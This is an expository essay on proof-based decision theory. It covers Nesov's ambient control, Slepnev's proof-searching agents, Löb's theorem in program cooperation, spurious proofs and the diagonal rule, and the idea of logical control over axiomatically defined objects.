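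The Prisoner's Dilemma is fair against the opponents in the table, but not in general. A player that reads the other's source code can respond to how the other decides. And if each player tries to decide by predicting the other, each prediction depends on the other, and neither player can finish. Slepnev therefore put the general one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players meet only once, outside the fair class. He thought that dealing with this circularity would require examining the other player's reasoning as well as its action.

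### Unequal payoffs

The example with the copy also relied on equal payoffs. When two copies return the same action, they get the same payoff, so a single program can serve both players even though each cares only about its own result. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays the second player 4 instead of 3. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation is still better for both players than mutual defection. But the second player now maximizes a different world program, and because the world program is part of the agent, the two players no longer run the same program.

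A reader of Nesov's post suggested passing each player a number, so that one program could play both roles with different payoffs. Nesov replied that it didn't seem natural to model different players with the same program. Under the suggestion, the players would again run identical code, but that code would still have to pursue two different goals.

If the players' code is not identical, the agent has to prove more about the second player. To show that the second player will cooperate, the agent must show that the second player finds a theorem that cooperating yields 4 and finds no theorem that defecting yields more. A single example is enough to prove the first claim, although the second player can find that theorem only if it can prove something similar about the agent. The second claim covers every proof up to the limit, and as with the predictor that stops early, the agent can neither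 write out the whole check nor prove that the theory is consistent. It therefore cannot prove that the second player won't derive a contradiction and conclude that defecting yields 42.

A reader tried to avoid the problem by assuming that the agents have a short proof that they act alike. Each could then prove that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation and defecting to mutual defection, so each would cooperate. Slepnev pointed out that the agents can't prove the last step, because it too assumes that the theory is consistent. He concluded that even slightly unequal payoffs seem to break "everything".

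His earlier program in *AI cooperation in practice* gets around this by searching only for a proof that both players return the same action. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two such programs can prove from their code that if such a proof exists, they both cooperate and so return the same action. Löb's theorem says that when a theory proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. A version with length limits shows that both programs will find the proof. Andrew Critch later proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

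Two programs of this kind can cooperate even if they have different code, proof systems and limits. They also defect against a defection rock, because no sound theory can prove that a cooperating program acts like one. Barasz and colleagues later built agents that also cooperate without needing identical code and never cooperate with a defector. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* gives five closely related methods for getting such results without Löb's theorem.

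The drawback of Slepnev's earlier program is that it doesn't compare utilities. It is written to favor cooperation, so if it can prove that it and its partner act alike, it will cooperate even with a partner it could safely exploit. In a comment under *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Slepnev contrasts this program with a later utility-maximizing agent that treats the two actions almost symmetrically, and says that results about the symmetric agent shouldn't need Löb's theorem.

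Nesov proposed a compromise in the 2010 discussion. The agent would cooperate as soon as it had proved that cooperating yields more than defecting, without finishing its search. An opponent would then need to show only that this proof exists. Slepnev expected the method to work but complained that it still favored cooperation. Another reader answered that if the theory is consistent, an agent that can prove defecting is better cannot also prove that cooperating is better, so it would defect. This impressed Slepnev.

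The reader eventually gave up on the approach for a different reason. If each player has a default action and departs from it only when it can prove that the other action is better, the players may never reach an outcome in which exactly one of them departs. The reader could not prove that they would reach such an outcome, even when it was best for both.

Slepnev doubted that any such repair would extend to games in general. If one utility-maximizing program played every game well against itself, its results would define a single correct solution to every bargaining problem. Based on the game theory literature, he thought it very unlikely that such a solution exists. His point was that players who can enforce an agreement still have to choose which one to make. The choice is easy in the equal-payoff Prisoner's Dilemma, because two copies that must act alike can only both cooperate or both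 defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation.

He illustrated the difficulty with a game in which two programs each ask for a whole number of dollars. If the requests total 10 or less, each program gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. An agent that faces a provable copy of itself can prove that asking for 5 yields 5, that asking for less yields less, and that asking for more yields nothing, so it asks for 5. Against a program that always asks for 9, the most it can prove it will get is 1, by asking for 1, so it does that. The program that always asks for 9 therefore gets more from playing the agent than a copy of the agent would.

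The reader who had proposed the algorithm didn't think this settled the matter. If someone installs the stubborn program because they expect the agent to give in, the agent's decision helps determine whether it faces that program, and its proofs should take this into account. If the stubborn program is there for an unrelated reason, refusing to give in won't remove it and will only lose the agent a dollar. But the reader admitted that he couldn't formalize the argument.

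## What the agent must not prove before it acts

Under ambient control, the agent has to prove facts about what other programs return to get the million from a predictor with unfamiliar code, or to cooperate with a copy. It also has its own complete source code, but while it is still searching, it must not prove which number `agent()` returns.

### Knowing the code but not the output

An agent can know its code without knowing its output, because a description can determine a number without stating it. "The smallest prime above 10^500" describes exactly one number. Anyone can prove that this number is odd, but hardly anyone could write it down without a computer. Nesov uses philosophers' terms for this difference, sense (the description) and denotation (the number). The code gives the agent a description of its action, and the agent uses that description in its proofs. It can carry out "return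 1" or "return 2", but it can't act on a description like "return whatever `agent()` returns", even though that would certainly be correct.

Nesov showed in 2010 that if an agent learned its action partway through its search for proofs, it would then take a different action. In the world where action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, an agent that proved `agent()==2` could also prove that returning 1 implies a payoff of a billion, so it would return 1.

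Knowing the outcome causes the same trouble by a slightly longer route. Suppose the agent has proved `world()==10` and is still searching.

1. The code of `world()` shows that "`agent()==1` implies `world()==5`".
2. The agent already has `world()==10`, so it can prove "`agent()==1` implies `world()==5` and `world()==10`".
3. A constant program can't have two results, and a contradiction implies anything. The agent can therefore prove "`agent()==1` implies `world()==1000000000`".
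4. The agent returns 1, and `world()` returns 5. The theory had proved that it returns 10.

This happens only if some action leads to a different outcome from the one the agent knows. If the world returns 7 whatever the agent does, the agent can prove `world()==7` without harm. If the agent can work out the result, Nesov takes that as a sign that the agent's choice doesn't control it. The agent can also safely prove that `world()` returns either 5 or 10, because this partial knowledge is consistent with what it proves about each action.

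### A theorem that the agent never reaches

In Newcomb's problem the agent returns 1, so `agent()==1` is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, but the proof that records the agent's run is far longer than the agent's length limit for proofs. Such a proof needs at least one line for each string that the agent checks. If the language has 50 distinct symbols and the limit is 100 symbols, the proof is more than 10^167 times too long.

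Nesov distinguishes what is provable in the theory from what the agent proves before it acts. Besides a limit on proof length, he mentions these ways to end the search for proofs: a clock, a cap on the number of proof steps, and a list of statements that end the search as soon as the agent proves one of them.

The agent can't get around this with a shorter proof, because it would have to rule out a better theorem later in its search. As Slepnev notes in the comments under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, that amounts to assuming its theory is consistent. With a large enough limit, the agent can prove at most that, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent returns 2 in the world that pays 5 or 10.

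Nesov pointed out that the agent needs no such assumption for proofs it has already checked. If it has checked every proof up to some length and none of them proves a certain statement, then that statement has no proof within that length, even if the theory is inconsistent. But this covers only the finished part of the search, and by the time the search is complete, the agent is ready to act.

The agent can prove that it returns 2 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it can also prove that if it returns 1, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. A proof that returning 1 is absurd would bring back the imaginary billion, but this isn't such a proof, because Peano arithmetic can't derive a contradiction from the statement that it is inconsistent. If it could, it would have proved its own consistency.

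### Telling the agent that it maximizes utility

The reader who proposed an axiom for maximizing utility was in effect trying to tell the agent how it would choose, and his axioms contradicted each other. He said he didn't see why an agent couldn't know that it maximizes utility. Nesov answered that it can, but that its decision has to remain unknown while it works out how the outcome depends on that decision, because what it finds determines the decision.

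The reader next considered having the agent reason about a provisional action, A, while the axiom restricted only the final action, FinalA. He recognized that it makes no sense for the world's payoffs to depend on the provisional action. But if they depend on the final action, the agent has to reason about that one, and the contradiction returns.

Another proposal in the thread avoids the contradiction. Its axioms state that, among all possible agents, any agent that takes one box receives 1,000,000 and any agent that takes both receives 1,000. The agent then does whatever the best-paid agent does. It can prove that it takes one box without contradiction, because the payoff for taking both boxes comes from a general statement about agents, some of which do take both.

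The drawback is that these axioms state outright how payoffs depend on decisions, which the agent was supposed to discover. Nesov had made the same complaint about the reader's earlier axioms. Still, the proposal suggests that deciding doesn't in itself require ignorance of one's choice. The agent needs that ignorance because it infers consequences from implications about its own output.

Philosophers also debate whether people can be certain of a choice while they are still making it. On a view inherited from Kant, predicting and deciding belong to different standpoints, so a person has to set aside any certainty about a choice to make it. Hieronymi (2026) disagrees in a draft paper, *Prediction and Decision*. She imagines paying neuroscientists to ensure that she decides to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning she chooses the couch, still certain that they will change her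 mind, and at 7:30 she thinks she may as well go. She can make this decision without losing confidence in the prediction, because she uses evidence to predict whether she will walk and reasons for walking to decide whether to. In her view, deciding is usually unreasonable when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, but an outcome can depend on a decision and still be certain. An opponent would say her certainty just shows that she has already decided. Even if Hieronymi is right, Nesov's restriction stands, because it comes from how his agent reasons about actions it doesn't take. A person who is certain of going for a walk doesn't infer that staying at home would pay a billion.

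### An implication that makes itself true

Proving its own action is one danger for the agent. Another is being misled by a spurious implication, one that is true only because the agent doesn't take the action in question. An exhaustive search makes such implications harmless, but it takes a lot of computation. An obvious way to shorten the search is to stop as soon as it has found one theorem for each action.

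Let S be the statement "`agent()==2` implies `world()==0`". Since `world()` returns 10 when the agent returns 2, S is true only if the agent does not return 2.

Suppose the agent searches in a particular order. For action 2, it first looks for a proof of S. For action 1, it first looks for a proof of "`agent()==1` implies `world()==5`". It considers other statements about an action only if it finds no proof of the first one within its limit. The trouble then arises as follows:

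1. Suppose S has a proof within the limit.
2. The agent finds this proof before it considers any other statement about action 2, so it records a utility of 0 for action 2.
3. It records 5 for action 1, because that theorem has a short proof from the code of `world()`.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, it returns 1.
5. It therefore does not return 2, so S is vacuously true.

This shows that if S is provable, S is true. Peano arithmetic can verify every step from the code, so it proves this conditional and, by Löb's theorem, S itself. Because the agent's proofs are limited in length, the argument needs the version of the theorem for bounded proofs, and the limit must be large enough. The agent then finds the proof of S, returns 1, and gets 5, without having proved anything false.

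Step 2 depends on the search order. If the agent considered theorems in an arbitrary order, it might find "`agent()==2` implies `world()==10`" before S and return 2. The argument needs an order in which any proof of S comes before proofs of competing statements, and the theory must be able to verify this without assuming its own consistency.

A simpler story in *Pitfalls with proofs*, an introduction for nonspecialists, omits the same assumption. Rob, a robot, takes an action whenever there is a proof that he will take it. If there is a proof that Rob will take 5 dollars when he could have had 10, he takes the 5 dollars. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The post concludes that Rob could be led to do anything. But the same reasoning would also yield a proof that he takes the 10 dollars, and a consistent theory can't prove both. A commenter raised this objection in general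 terms. The reasoning works for one of the two actions if Rob's program gives priority to proofs about that action.

### Slepnev's misleading proof searcher

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs endanger this kind of agent. Nesov and another forum member asked for a precise example, and Slepnev supplied one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. In his example, a separate program called `searcher()` looks for a proof, and the agent only checks what it receives.

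```
def world():
    if agent(searcher()) == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10

def agent(proof):
    if shows_best(proof, 1):
        return 1
    if shows_best(proof, 2):
        return 2
    return own_choice()
```

The function `shows_best(proof, a)` checks whether `proof` is a valid proof that action a yields some utility u while any other action yields at most u. If the proof fails this test for both actions, the agent decides by some method of its own.

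The program `searcher()` goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, the statement that if the agent returns 1, `world()` returns 5, and otherwise `world()` returns at most 5. Anyone who reads the code would reject the second half, because the other action yields 10.

Suppose X has a proof. Then `searcher()` finds it, and the agent verifies it and returns 1. `world()` then returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is vacuously true because the agent returned 1. So if X is provable, X is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof and gets 5.

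This argument needs no further assumption about search order, because `searcher()` ignores every statement except X. As Nesov pointed out, `searcher()` is dangerous because it rejects natural proofs in favor of a spurious one and because the agent acts on whatever it supplies. An ordinary search, by contrast, accepts any proof of the right form.

Slepnev warned that a search could also become misleading by accident. Suppose the branch that returns 10 runs a long calculation first. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof for action 1 can skip it, so it may be much shorter. A program that tries to save time by starting with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious proof first. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same proof would lead the agent to the right action, so good results don't show that the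 search is reliable.

One reader tried to mislead a more ordinary agent by changing only the world program. This agent goes through proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one of the right form. Slepnev objected that the agent might find some other proof first, so the reader couldn't apply Löb's theorem just by inspecting the code. The reader tried several repairs. In the last one, the world program searched for proofs in a stronger theory, which has the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom. Slepnev questioned one step, and the thread ended without an example that both accepted.

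### The diagonal rule

One defense is to have the agent search, before it compares utilities, for proofs that it won't take some action, such as a proof that "`agent()` does not return 1". If it finds one, it immediately returns that action. Nesov worked out this diagonal rule in April 2011, and Slepnev used it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* under the name "playing chicken with the universe".

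If the agent finds a proof that it won't take an action, it takes that action. Suppose one of the proofs it checks showed that `agent()` does not return 1. The agent would then return 1, and the theory would have proved something false. The rule therefore ensures that a sound theory contains no such proof among those the agent checks, even though the agent never uses the rule.

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) explains the idea through the halting problem. Suppose a program could correctly predict whether any given program halts. One could then write a program that computes the prediction about itself and does the opposite, so no such universal predictor can exist. A more limited predictor needn't make a mistake about such a program, because it may never reach a prediction. The agent uses the same trick against its own proof search.

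The rule excludes spurious implications as well as direct self-predictions. In the world that gives 5 or 10, the theory proves that returning 2 implies 10. If it also proved S, that returning 2 implies 0, the two implications together would prove that the agent does not return 2. The agent would then return 2 and get 10. The argument for S therefore fails at step 4, because a proof of S no longer leads the agent to return 1. Peano arithmetic can't show that if S is provable, then S is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

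The diagonal check works only if it covers long enough proofs before the agent compares utilities. Suppose the plain implications have proofs of at most 1,000 symbols. An agent that goes through proofs in order of length will have a theorem for each action by the time it reaches 1,000 symbols. If two of these theorems conflicted about the same action, their proofs would combine into a proof, a little over 2,000 symbols long, that the agent doesn't take that action, so the diagonal check has to extend that far. Nesov concluded that the agent will then act only on the plain implications.

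But the programmer has to know the figure of 1,000 in advance. A reader also noted that the length of the check is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen proofs about the agent. Nesov agreed this was possible. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the proofs there don't depend on the details of the agent's code.

Slepnev describes two versions that don't need this figure. In one, the agent has a halting oracle and can check whether a proof of any length exists, so it applies the diagonal rule without a length limit, finds a utility for each action, and returns the action with the highest utility. In his 2012 version, which has no oracle, the agent searches until it has one theorem for each action, then applies the diagonal rule to all proofs shorter than 10^L, where L is the length of the longest proof it found. This can fail if a spurious proof is exponentially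 shorter than the plain one. The oracle version also needs a theory that is sound, not just consistent, because the theory can't always prove that the oracle's answers are correct, and so might prove something false about the agent's action while remaining consistent.

The diagonal rule doesn't give the agent a proof of what each action leads to. If the theory proves no utility for some action, Slepnev's oracle agent can't finish comparing its actions. He said this often happens in games where the players aren't symmetric. A reader asked how the agent would fare in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that cooperates only if both players make the same move. Slepnev argued that the agent would fail to decide and the opponent would defect, but the reader found a mistake in the argument. They proved some partial results but didn't settle the question.

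*Pitfalls with proofs* describes another gap, using a problem from Abram Demski. Rob, now willing to defy proofs about his own actions, has to cross a river. Swimming has a utility of 0, and crossing a bridge safely has a utility of 1. A troll under the bridge can read Rob's mind and will blow up the bridge if he crosses without expecting to benefit. Suppose Rob proves that the bridge will blow up if he crosses. If he crossed anyway, he would not expect to benefit, so the troll would blow up the bridge. This shows that if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, so Rob swims.

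Rob proves that crossing is bad, not that it is impossible, so the diagonal rule doesn't exclude his proof. One could reply that the troll responds to how Rob decides as well as to what he does, so the problem isn't fair in Slepnev's sense.

### When the agent can compute the prediction

The agent can also lose its control by knowing another program's output. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is much weaker than the agent. It can read only fairly short proofs, while the agent can simulate the predictor's whole run and still have time to search. Slepnev posted this problem in 2011, and LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists later posts about it.

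Once the agent has computed the prediction, the contents of the second box are a known constant. Taking both boxes yields 1,000 more whatever that constant is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent gets only 1,000 despite its extra computing power.

If the agent couldn't simulate the predictor, it might have proved that each action implies a different prediction. Here both actions imply the same prediction, so the agent no longer controls it. Nesov compares this with the restriction on self-prediction. The agent has to consider more than one action to make a choice, and those actions have to lead to more than one outcome for the choice to matter.

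The agent may not be making a mistake. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* pointed out that in two formal models of the problem, the agent's theory doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. So as far as the agent can prove, the predictor might have derived something false about the agent, and taking both boxes is a reasonable response to an unreliable predictor. The commenter was still worried that the agent can prove that taking one box yields 0 but can't prove that it yields 1,000,000.

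Nesov's proposed solution is to apply the diagonal rule to the predictor. He assumes that the predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box and predicts both boxes if it finds none. The agent receives an extra instruction: if it proves within a small number of steps, M, that the predictor expects one box, it takes both. In a sound theory the agent can't find such a proof:

1. Suppose the agent proves within M steps that the predictor expects one box.
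2. If this is true, the predictor has found a proof that the agent takes one box.
3. The extra instruction makes the agent take both boxes.
4. So either the agent or the predictor has proved something false.

The agent therefore can't prove within M steps that the predictor expects one box. But it may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor expects one box. Nesov suggests that gaining control over an event could mean being able to predict it only on the assumption of a particular action.

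Slepnev asked whether the predictor would foresee that the agent takes both boxes. Nesov replied that the agent would take both only if it proved the prediction outright, which the rule prevents. Wei Dai saw a different problem. If the predictor does expect the agent to take one box, this can be proved by simulating the predictor's run, and an agent that checks every proof up to a large enough length will find that proof.

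Nesov answered that his agent wouldn't search that far. It would act as soon as it had proved the conditional statement, long before it could simulate the predictor. Stopping early would leave most of a powerful agent's power unused, but it might also make the agent simple enough for the predictor to predict, and the agent would then get the million.

Wei Dai also asked how the agent should know which parts of the world to treat as opponents, since a world program doesn't label its predictors. Nesov thought it might be good for the agent to make all sorts of facts unpredictable in this way, provided it could still predict them given its own action. He had no complete algorithm for this, and his open problems included proving that the agent and the predictor both settle on one-boxing.

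## Controlling things defined by axioms instead of programs

So far the agent has controlled only the results of programs, a restriction Nesov dropped in his October 2010 post. All the agent does with `world()` is prove statements about it, and one can prove statements about anything with a precise enough definition.

### Names for the action and the utility

Nesov starts from a first-order theory, one whose statements can be about all or some of its objects, as in "every number has a successor". Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, are both first-order theories. He adds two constants to the theory's language, A for the agent's actual action and U for the actual utility. A constant names one object, as "0" does. He defines each constant with its own axioms.

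If the agent is a program, arithmetic has a formula w(n) that expresses "the agent's program halts and returns n", and the axiom for A is w(A). The axiom for U comes from the world program in the same way. In Newcomb's problem, the two moral arguments become "A=1 implies U=1,000,000" and "A=2 implies U=1,000".

A reader objected that a definition can't extend a theory, because it produces no new theorems. Nesov answered that it does produce new theorems containing the new symbol, although one can translate each back into the old language. For example, defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" makes it a theorem that all bachelors are unmarried men, but adds no information about men.

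The axioms can define U as any mathematical structure, such as a real number or an infinite set, not just as a program. One commenter gave the example of Newton's laws, which ZFC can express but which, he said, no program can compute exactly. An agent that is an ordinary program could still use ZFC to derive the conservation of energy from these laws and act on it.

Moral arguments still work when U is defined by axioms instead of a program. When the agent acts on "A=X implies U=Y" by performing X, A=X is a theorem, so U=Y is one too, and U equals Y in every structure that satisfies the axioms. This reasoning doesn't need code for U, but all the axioms together must be consistent, and they must constrain U enough. If the only axiom for U were "U is at least 5", the agent would have no moral argument for any action.

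Nesov found it surprising that A can also be defined in any correct way, even one that gives no method for computing the action. Some correct definitions may still be more useful than others to an agent looking for proofs.

### Why A is not a possible action

The agent has to perform whatever its best moral argument recommends, so it needs a list of formulas that it can recognize and carry out. Nesov insists that it recognizes them as text, regardless of their meaning. In his example, the agent pulls the second lever if it selects the formula "2+2" or the formula "5". It can do nothing with the formula "4", even though arithmetic proves that 2+2=4, because "4" isn't on its list.

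"A" isn't on the list of possible actions either, since it means "return whatever `agent()` returns". The agent can prove "A=A implies U=U" in one line, but this gives it no utility value to compare with the one in "A=2 implies U=1,000". Nesov therefore requires a moral argument to link a formula from that list to one from a similar list of possible utilities.

Nesov's point here was only about which formulas are on the list. One reader took it to mean that the agent can't prove A=1 or A=2, which is also true, since such a proof would spoil the agent's reasoning about the other action.

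### Preference as a set of axioms

Nesov calls the axioms for U the agent's preference. In most decision theory, a preference ranks outcomes, and a separate description of the world specifies which outcomes the agent can bring about. Nesov's preference includes both the ranking and the description. In Newcomb's problem, it is the whole definition of `world()`, which covers how the predictor fills the boxes and what their contents are worth. The agent is likewise the set of axioms for A, so a decision problem consists of these two definitions.

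These definitions also determine which worlds are possible. Nesov reserves the term "possible worlds" for outcomes that appear in moral arguments the agent proves. Any whole number might serve as a utility, but in Newcomb's problem the moral arguments the agent proves contain only 1,000 and 1,000,000. So 1,001,000, the payoff people hope for when they take both boxes, isn't a possible world, even though the agent can rank it.

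Once the agent has its moral arguments, it can discard its preference. It proves these arguments, the set M, from the background theory S, the axioms AX for its action A, and the axioms UX for its utility U. Nesov observes that S, AX and M are then enough to define U without UX. In Newcomb's problem, S and AX prove A=1, and M contains "A=1 implies U=1,000,000", so together they prove U=1,000,000. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which moral argument will apply, because it chooses an action that appears in one of the arguments in M.

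A reader asked why one would describe the agent this way, since it actually reasons from UX. Nesov replied that the exchange of axioms shows the purpose of the reasoning. The agent starts with a definition of U that generally doesn't mention A, and ends with one that expresses U in terms of A.

But the new definition contains much less information than the old one, and nothing about boxes or predictors. The moral argument for taking both boxes doesn't help define U, because S and AX disprove A=2. Changing that argument to "A=2 implies U=0" would still leave U equal to 1,000,000. So M preserves the value of U, but how useful M is as a guide to action depends on how and when the agent proved it.

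### Inferring the utility function

The gardener with the greenhouse heater started with a function f(x), the kind of explicit dependence that Nesov thinks a decision problem should not supply. His agent has to find its own function, which he calls a utility function. A function F qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- The agent proves F(A)=U.
- For every possible action X, the agent proves F(X)=Z, where Z is a possible utility, such as a number written out in digits.

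A utility function yields a moral argument for each action. If A=X, then F(A)=F(X), so U=F(X), and the agent knows which number F(X) is.

For Newcomb's problem, let F(1)=1,000,000 and F(2)=1,000. The first condition holds because the two moral arguments give U=F(1) if A=1 and U=F(2) if A=2, so F(A)=U in either case. The agent has proved this without finding out whether A=1 or A=2. The second condition holds because the definition of F includes its values at 1 and 2.

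Other candidates fail one of the conditions:

| Candidate | Can the agent prove F(A)=U before it acts? | Can it prove a number for each action? |
|---|---|---|
| F(1)=1,000,000 and F(2)=1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| F(X)=U for every X | Yes | No |
| F(X)=1,000,000 for every X | No | Yes |
| F(1)=1,000,000 and F(2)=1,001,000 | No | Yes |

The constant function F(X)=U meets the first condition trivially, but it is useless because it assigns "U" to both actions, and the agent can't rank them without knowing U's value. Nesov's original wording could be read as allowing this function, so he revised the definition to exclude it. In a world where U is 7 whatever the agent does, the agent can safely prove U=7, and then the constant function is the right one.

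The last candidate is the payoff table with the prediction fixed at one box. Since the agent does take one box, F(A)=U is true of this function, but the agent can't prove it without first proving that A isn't 2. To prove the equation while A is still unknown, the agent needs a function that fits what it can derive about the other action as well as being right about the action it takes.

Nesov uses this to argue that there is only one utility function on the possible actions:

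1. Suppose F and G are both utility functions, and that for some possible action X the agent proves F(X)=Y and G(X)=Z, with Y and Z different.
2. If A=X, then F(A)=U gives U=Y, and G(A)=U gives U=Z.
3. The agent can therefore prove that A=X leads to a contradiction.
4. It could then prove that X implies any utility at all, which is the collapse that its search or the diagonal rule is supposed to prevent.

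So F and G agree on every possible action, provided, as before, that the theory is consistent and the proof limit is high enough. They may differ on impossible actions. If the agent can return only 1 or 2, it doesn't matter that one utility function might give 50 for 3 and another 60.

A utility function is also more practical than a list of moral arguments when there are many actions. Suppose the agent names a whole number X up to a million and receives a utility of 600X − X². An agent that considered each action separately would have to prove a million implications. An agent that proves U = 600A − A² has only one formula to maximize, and algebra gives 300 as the best choice, with a utility of 90,000. Nesov concluded that one can recast decision-making as proving things about a utility function that the agent's program and its preference together already define.

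### Is anything exempt?

Nesov wrote that, in principle, anything can be defined by axioms and so can be subject to ambient control. The thing the agent controls doesn't have to change over time or follow deterministic laws. Only the step from the definition to what it defines has to be fixed.

Nesov's claim doesn't rule out any category of thing in advance, whether past events or numbers, but an agent may still control very little. If U is 1 when 7 is prime and 0 otherwise, for instance, there is only one possible world, and Nesov calls such a definition constant with respect to the agent. The premise is also easier to accept for numbers than for something like the weather in Paris, which nobody knows how to capture in axioms.

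Another forum member doubted that "control" was the right word. He wrote that whether he has an even number of eyes open is a function of him, but he wouldn't say he controls this parity, because it is abstract. If a lamp lit up whenever the number was even, he would say he controlled the lamp. Someone replied that the parity is no further from the underlying physics than the fact that an eye is open, and that "the lamp is on" is fairly abstract too.

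Nesov answered instead that a decision theory needs a notion of control to show the agent what its possible decisions lead to, so that the agent can use its preference to evaluate the results. If an agent can care about abstract things, the notion of control has to cover them. The physical world can then be treated as one more mathematical structure.

His critic said that people could use words as they pleased, but worried that their choice of words would affect what they valued. "You control something as real as your laptop" sounds like a reason to act, whereas "this abstraction happens to be a function of you" is easy to dismiss. He also thought that preferences about infinite abstractions would add the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. Nesov admitted that this was scary. He had hoped to restrict preferences to the behavior of programs, as Wei Dai's theory does,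 but had come to think that some preferences can't be restated that way.

The critic expected that without a notion of which world is real, people would end up with many decision theories and contradictory advice. Nesov thought "the real world" was useless as a basic concept for studying decisions, though it might be possible to define it roughly, as one can roughly define "chair". He thought evolution made people care mostly about real things, but imprecisely, so some of what they value may be outside the real world. He didn't say how to find out what that is. He also said the current version of ambient decision theory had known philosophical and mathematical bugs.

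The parity example is a weak objection to the formal idea, because the agent can prove what each of its options does to the parity. The critic's point about value is stronger, because a proof that an abstract object depends on an agent's action gives the agent no reason to care about that object.

### Chaitin's constant

In December 2011 a forum member extended the idea in response to *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, in which the agent has some influence on the universal prior, a probability distribution over strings of bits that mixes the outputs of all programs. He replaced the prior with Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal computer halts if coin flips supply its program. No program can compute all the digits of this constant, which MathWorld's *Chaitin's Constant* gives as a sum in which each halting program of n bits contributes 2^−n.

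Suppose a program of 1,000 bits runs the agent, halts if the agent returns 1, and otherwise loops forever. The agent adds 2^−1000 to the sum by returning 1. Other programs in the sum also depend on the agent, and some halt only if it doesn't return 1, so the total effect depends on how the computer encodes its programs. But the agent's action does seem to affect the constant.

Anyone who knew the digits of the constant could work out which programs halt, so the constant can serve as a halting oracle. Programs that consult this oracle have their own halting problem, which only a stronger oracle can solve, and so on without end. These levels correspond to the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts statements about numbers by their logical complexity. An agent that influences the constant therefore seemed to influence every level of the hierarchy, though the forum member had expected the first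 oracle to keep that influence from reaching the higher ones.

Paul Christiano, who later worked on cooperation between programs that read each other's code, saw no problem. Another participant explained that an agent that controls the result of any fixed program already controls a mathematical fact, so the hierarchy is just a more impressive example.

However, by a standard result, a sound theory such as Peano arithmetic can settle only finitely many of the constant's digits. If the agent proved "A=1 implies that the digit is 0" and then returned 1, the theory would have settled that digit. So the agent can base its action on such a proof for only finitely many digits, and perhaps for none. It can much more easily control whether the 1,000-bit program halts.

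Nesov's reply in the thread fits this. He wrote that an agent controls something to the extent that the thing's dependence on the agent's actions affects what the agent does. An agent might even control a superintelligence that knows everything about the agent, but only if the agent can predict how the superintelligence would respond to each action, which it probably can't do unless the superintelligence lets it.

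Nesov admitted that he didn't understand how the stronger player would let a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it control its decision. He suggested that the stronger player is really dealing with whatever explains the paper, such as the person who wrote on it. A reader thought control was simple once properly analyzed, but Nesov said he was still trying to figure it out.

### The body or the computation

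Nesov's most extreme example of control is a "universal log program", which runs every program on every input and writes each step on an endless tape. He argued that although this program is short and takes no input, a mathematician's choice of breakfast controls part of the tape, because one of the logged programs has the structure of that decision.

A commenter accepted that the breakfast and the tape both depend on the result of one abstract computation, but asked who the controller was. If the mathematician is the computation, he controls the tape, but then he inhabits the log program as much as he inhabits the world. If he is a particular body at a breakfast table, it seems misleading to say that he controls the tape, since the computation controls both him and the tape.

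Nesov allowed the first reading. He added that the log program still doesn't explicitly include the mathematician, and that it would take hard work to find out how the tape depends on him. A description of the mathematician's own world does include him explicitly. Nesov thought this was the only difference between controlling one's own surroundings and controlling a world with no causal connection to them.

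This doesn't really answer the question about the body. Under Nesov's definitions, the agent is a set of axioms for A, so the body is only one of the places where the computation runs. Someone who identifies with the body can accept every proof and still deny that he is the one in control. The commenter suspected this was a quibble about words.

He also couldn't see how people could threaten anyone in a causally separate world or receive a reply, even if they do control such worlds in this sense. Nesov suggested that the inhabitants of both worlds could study the log program, which is simple enough for anyone to analyze. Their conclusions about it can affect their decisions, and each side's conclusions might depend on the other's choices. Nesov gave no example of an agent proving such a dependence, and an agent would need that proof before it could act on the dependence.

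### The problems that Nesov left open

Nesov ended his October post with a list of open problems. The first concerned a condition he hadn't formalized, that the agent still has time to search. His argument that the agent can't know its own action relies on this condition. A commenter found the problems about instrumental values (things worth having for what they lead to) and about agents in games interesting. He couldn't see how an agent could do without a utility function, and he agreed with Nesov that one of the problems was impossible, perhaps for reasons like Gödel's.

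He raised another problem himself. Real agents have to simplify, so if two strategies give the same result in 99% of situations, an agent can sensibly ignore those situations and compare the strategies on the rest. When he tried to formalize this shortcut, his agent lost at Newcomb's problem, perhaps because it treated the contents of the second box as the same for both options.

Researchers made the most progress on the first problem. The diagonal rule and Slepnev's versions with and without a halting oracle replaced the vague time condition with definite ones. Work on games produced programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without being identical, but no general method for players with unequal payoffs. Slepnev's later agents all still compare utilities and have no separate notion of instrumental value.

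The general concept remained an open problem for longer. Nesov regarded his idea as basically the same as "logical control", a term Wei Dai and Yudkowsky used. In November 2016 Andrew Critch, who had proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem, published *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* for mathematicians and logicians looking for something to work on. Its first problem was "Defining logical control".

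## Logical implication compared with causal models

Causal models give a precise account of control, so one way to define logical control is to extend them. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and its successor, functional decision theory, both do this.

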